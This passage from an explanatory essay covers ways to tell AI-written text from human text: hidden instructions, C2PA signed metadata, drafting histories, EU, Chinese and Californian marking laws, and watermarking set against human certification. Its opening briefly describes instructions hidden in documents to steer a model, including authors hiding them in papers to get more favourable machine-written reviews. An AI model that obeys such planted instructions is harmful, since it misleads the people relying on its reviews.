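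Hidden instructions work only when the investigator controls a document that the writer is likely to give to a model, so they can't help a newspaper reader or a Wikipedia editor. Rao and colleagues warn that authors could also misuse the technique by hiding instructions in their papers to get more favourable machine-written reviews.

### Signed metadata

A company can also attach a signed record to a file. It signs with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check who issued the record and whether anyone has altered it. The main standard is C2PA, which camera makers and photo-editing programs also use. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, says C2PA is the only technology that meets the EU code's description of signed metadata.

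Forging a valid signature without the key is practically impossible, so false positives should be extremely rare. But the signed record is attached to the file, so copying a paragraph into an email leaves the record behind. The labels that Wikipedia's software looks for on the clipboard can survive that first copy, but they are unsigned, so anyone could fake them.

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that uploading an image or changing its format can remove the metadata that records its origin, so the company also adds a watermark. OpenAI's checking tool draws no firm conclusion when it finds neither metadata nor a watermark. For text, signed metadata is most useful when a reader receives the original file from its publisher, and much less useful for an essay pasted into a web form.

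### Drafting histories

Writers can keep evidence that they wrote a text themselves. Many word processors save dated versions of a document, and some tools record each keystroke and paste. A history that shows an essay growing over two weeks, with abandoned sentences and rearranged paragraphs, is much more likely if the student wrote it than if a chatbot did. The sudden appearance of 1,500 words is weaker evidence of AI use, because people also paste in their own work from other files.

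A student can stage a revision history by typing out a chatbot's words, because the history records typing and revision but not where the ideas came from. A panel would learn more by asking the student to explain particular changes, although forgetting them doesn't prove cheating either.

Recording everyone's drafts would also be intrusive. A detailed history shows when people work, what they decided not to say and perhaps the names of confidential sources. People who dictate, write by hand or use assistive software may have a history that looks suspicious, or none. A fairer rule would let accused writers offer their drafts in their defence without treating a refusal to share them as an admission. In Orion Newby's dispute with Adelphi University, a detailed record might have shown whether Grammarly had corrected his sentences or generated them.

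### What the law requires for text

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Providers that break the rule risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

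The code of practice is voluntary, but the European Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow it. According to the Commission, those that signed the part for providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the code calls for watermarks on free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Providers can choose whether to keep logs or "fingerprints" of output, which someone could later compare with a text. Their terms of service must forbid users to remove the watermark, according to ArentFox Schiff.

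The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission's final guidelines exempt translations, source code and short outputs from marking, so Anthropic does more than they require by watermarking translations. By 2 February 2027, providers must also have a way to make their watermark detection work across companies. A publisher might then not have to consult each company separately.

Since 2 August, Article 50(4) has required people and organisations that use AI to produce text to label it if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the duty does not apply if the text has had genuine, documented human review or editorial control by someone who holds legal responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper can therefore publish a properly edited AI article without telling its readers. Leftover chatbot text in the article would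 undermine the newspaper's claim to this exemption.

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible notices on many kinds of generated text and hidden labels in file metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and alert readers, and the measures ban maliciously removing or forging labels. Both kinds of label are easy to lose, because someone can copy the words without the notice or the file.

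California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026. Its marking requirements cover images, video and audio but not text, so they don't help determine whether AI wrote an essay.

### Marking machine text or certifying human text

The EU and China put the duty to mark text mainly on those who generate it. The alternative is for people to certify that they wrote a text themselves. The US Authors Guild, for example, runs a "Human Authored" scheme for books that relies on the author's word. The argument for certification is that honest writers have a reason to cooperate, while dishonest people will always be able to find a model that doesn't mark its text.

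Watermarking AI text and certifying human text leave different people under suspicion. If 2,000 of 10,000 texts are machine-written and a checker can find watermarks in 60% of those, 8,800 texts have no detectable mark, and 800 of them, or 9%, are machine-written. If there are instead no watermarks, but half of the human authors certify their work and nobody lies, 6,000 texts are uncertified, and 4,000 of them are human. Anyone who treats a missing certificate as proof of AI use will then be wrong two thirds of the time, and false certificates would make the system even less useful.

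Certifying human text also reverses the usual presumption that whoever signs a text wrote it. Marking machine text preserves that presumption, because an accuser has to find a mark. If institutions come to expect certificates, writers will have to prove that they wrote their work, which is hard for those who kept no drafts and impossible for many who have died.

That burden is more reasonable when people accept it in advance. A literary prize could tell entrants to keep their drafts and ask finalists to discuss them, since entering is voluntary and only a few people would have to produce anything. But it would be unfair to hold missing drafts against a writer who entered before the prize asked anyone to keep them. A university that can expel a student should still have to prove its accusation.
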